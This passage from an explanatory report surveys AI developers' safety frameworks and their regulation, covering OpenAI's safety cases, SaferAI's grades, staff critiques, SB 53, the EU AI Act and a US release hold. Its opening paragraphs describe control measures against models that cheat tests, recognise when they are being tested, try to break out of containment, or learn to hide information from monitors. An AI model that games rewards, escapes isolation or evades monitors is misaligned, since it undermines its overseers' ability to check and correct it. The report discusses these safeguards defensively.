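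For alignment training, developers would remove exercises that reward cheating and penalise models that exploit the test environment. They would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop training if that rate reaches a set level. For containment, they would keep testing their isolation by having models from the current training run try to break out. For monitoring, they would store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and have an alarm automatically pause a run before it does harm.

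OpenAI also recommends hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that score its answers. Otherwise, the model might learn to write reasoning that earns a good score and leave out information a monitor needs.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. By November, the company said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, which slowed its releases.

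Other industries have used safety cases for decades, and Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI researchers for borrowing the name but using the method mainly to justify release. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because the finished aircraft did not crash in a test. A proper safety case starts with development and continues until the system is retired.

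By that standard, OpenAI's proposal is an improvement, because it calls for evidence while people can still change how a model learns. But it is vulnerable to what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that approves what a company has already decided to do. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan guards against this with an expert board that can refuse permission. At OpenAI, internal advisers may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but no outside body can stop a training run.

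On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that all developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards.

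One measure of progress that OpenAI proposes is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Developers can calculate perplexity early and with little computation, and can use it to compare models if they test them all on the same text, divided in the same way. But it may miss abilities that a model acquires later, when training rewards it for solving problems, so OpenAI would use it alongside other tests.

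### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores are not simply the result of criteria that no AI company can meet.

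The most relevant weakness is vague language about stopping. Many companies write in their frameworks that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", without making clear who has the final decision. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measure their risk against their competitors' risk, which could allow standards to fall everywhere at once. Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance, so outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards will be ready in time.

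The grades measure only documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, so its score of 34 percent may no longer hold. Events that year gave further reason for caution about relying on the documents, since OpenAI paused on occasions when no threshold required it and Anthropic removed the firmest promise in its policy.

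Some former employees think that better documents would not solve the problem. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes his statement that companies were not nearly careful enough, and that people needed to look beyond specific rules or laws to the culture inside them. His claim is hard to test from outside, but it fits how staff responded to the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, which they saw but did not act on strongly enough.

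Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. It could make the frameworks easier to compare by giving them common definitions. Whether it makes them stricter will depend on who can overrule the companies that created it.

### What the law requires

Existing laws mostly require companies to have a framework and follow it. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one that covers their approach to internal use, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share sale in November 2026, so a fine of that size would have little influence on whether it paused.

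Such a law can also encourage vagueness, since a company can lower its risk of a violation by promising less. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own policy. The promises in the legal document can differ from those in the one that guides the company's decisions.

The European Union comes closer to making progress conditional on safety. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and they can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Companies that sign promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they themselves judge the risks acceptable, though the EU's AI Office can examine that judgement.

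The US government has held back models despite having no general law on safeguards. In June 2026, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and to seek approval for each customer in the meantime. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* describes this as a licensing system in practice, but one without defined standards for what makes a model safe to release. As a result, a company cannot know in advance which safeguards it will need for approval.

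The companies' proposals for a federal law have moved towards stronger controls. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) supported compulsory government evaluation of the most capable models before release, but not giving the government power to block their release. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. The plan also required companies to protect the weights of unreleased models. OpenAI's November proposal gives much more weight to safeguards that come before capability.

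Amodei now wants regulators to be able to block the training, internal use and release of models that cross a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This is close to the promise Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would bind every company and regulators would enforce it. It would still be a just-in-time rule, so legislators would have to decide separately how to get companies to start work on the slow safeguards before a model reaches the threshold.
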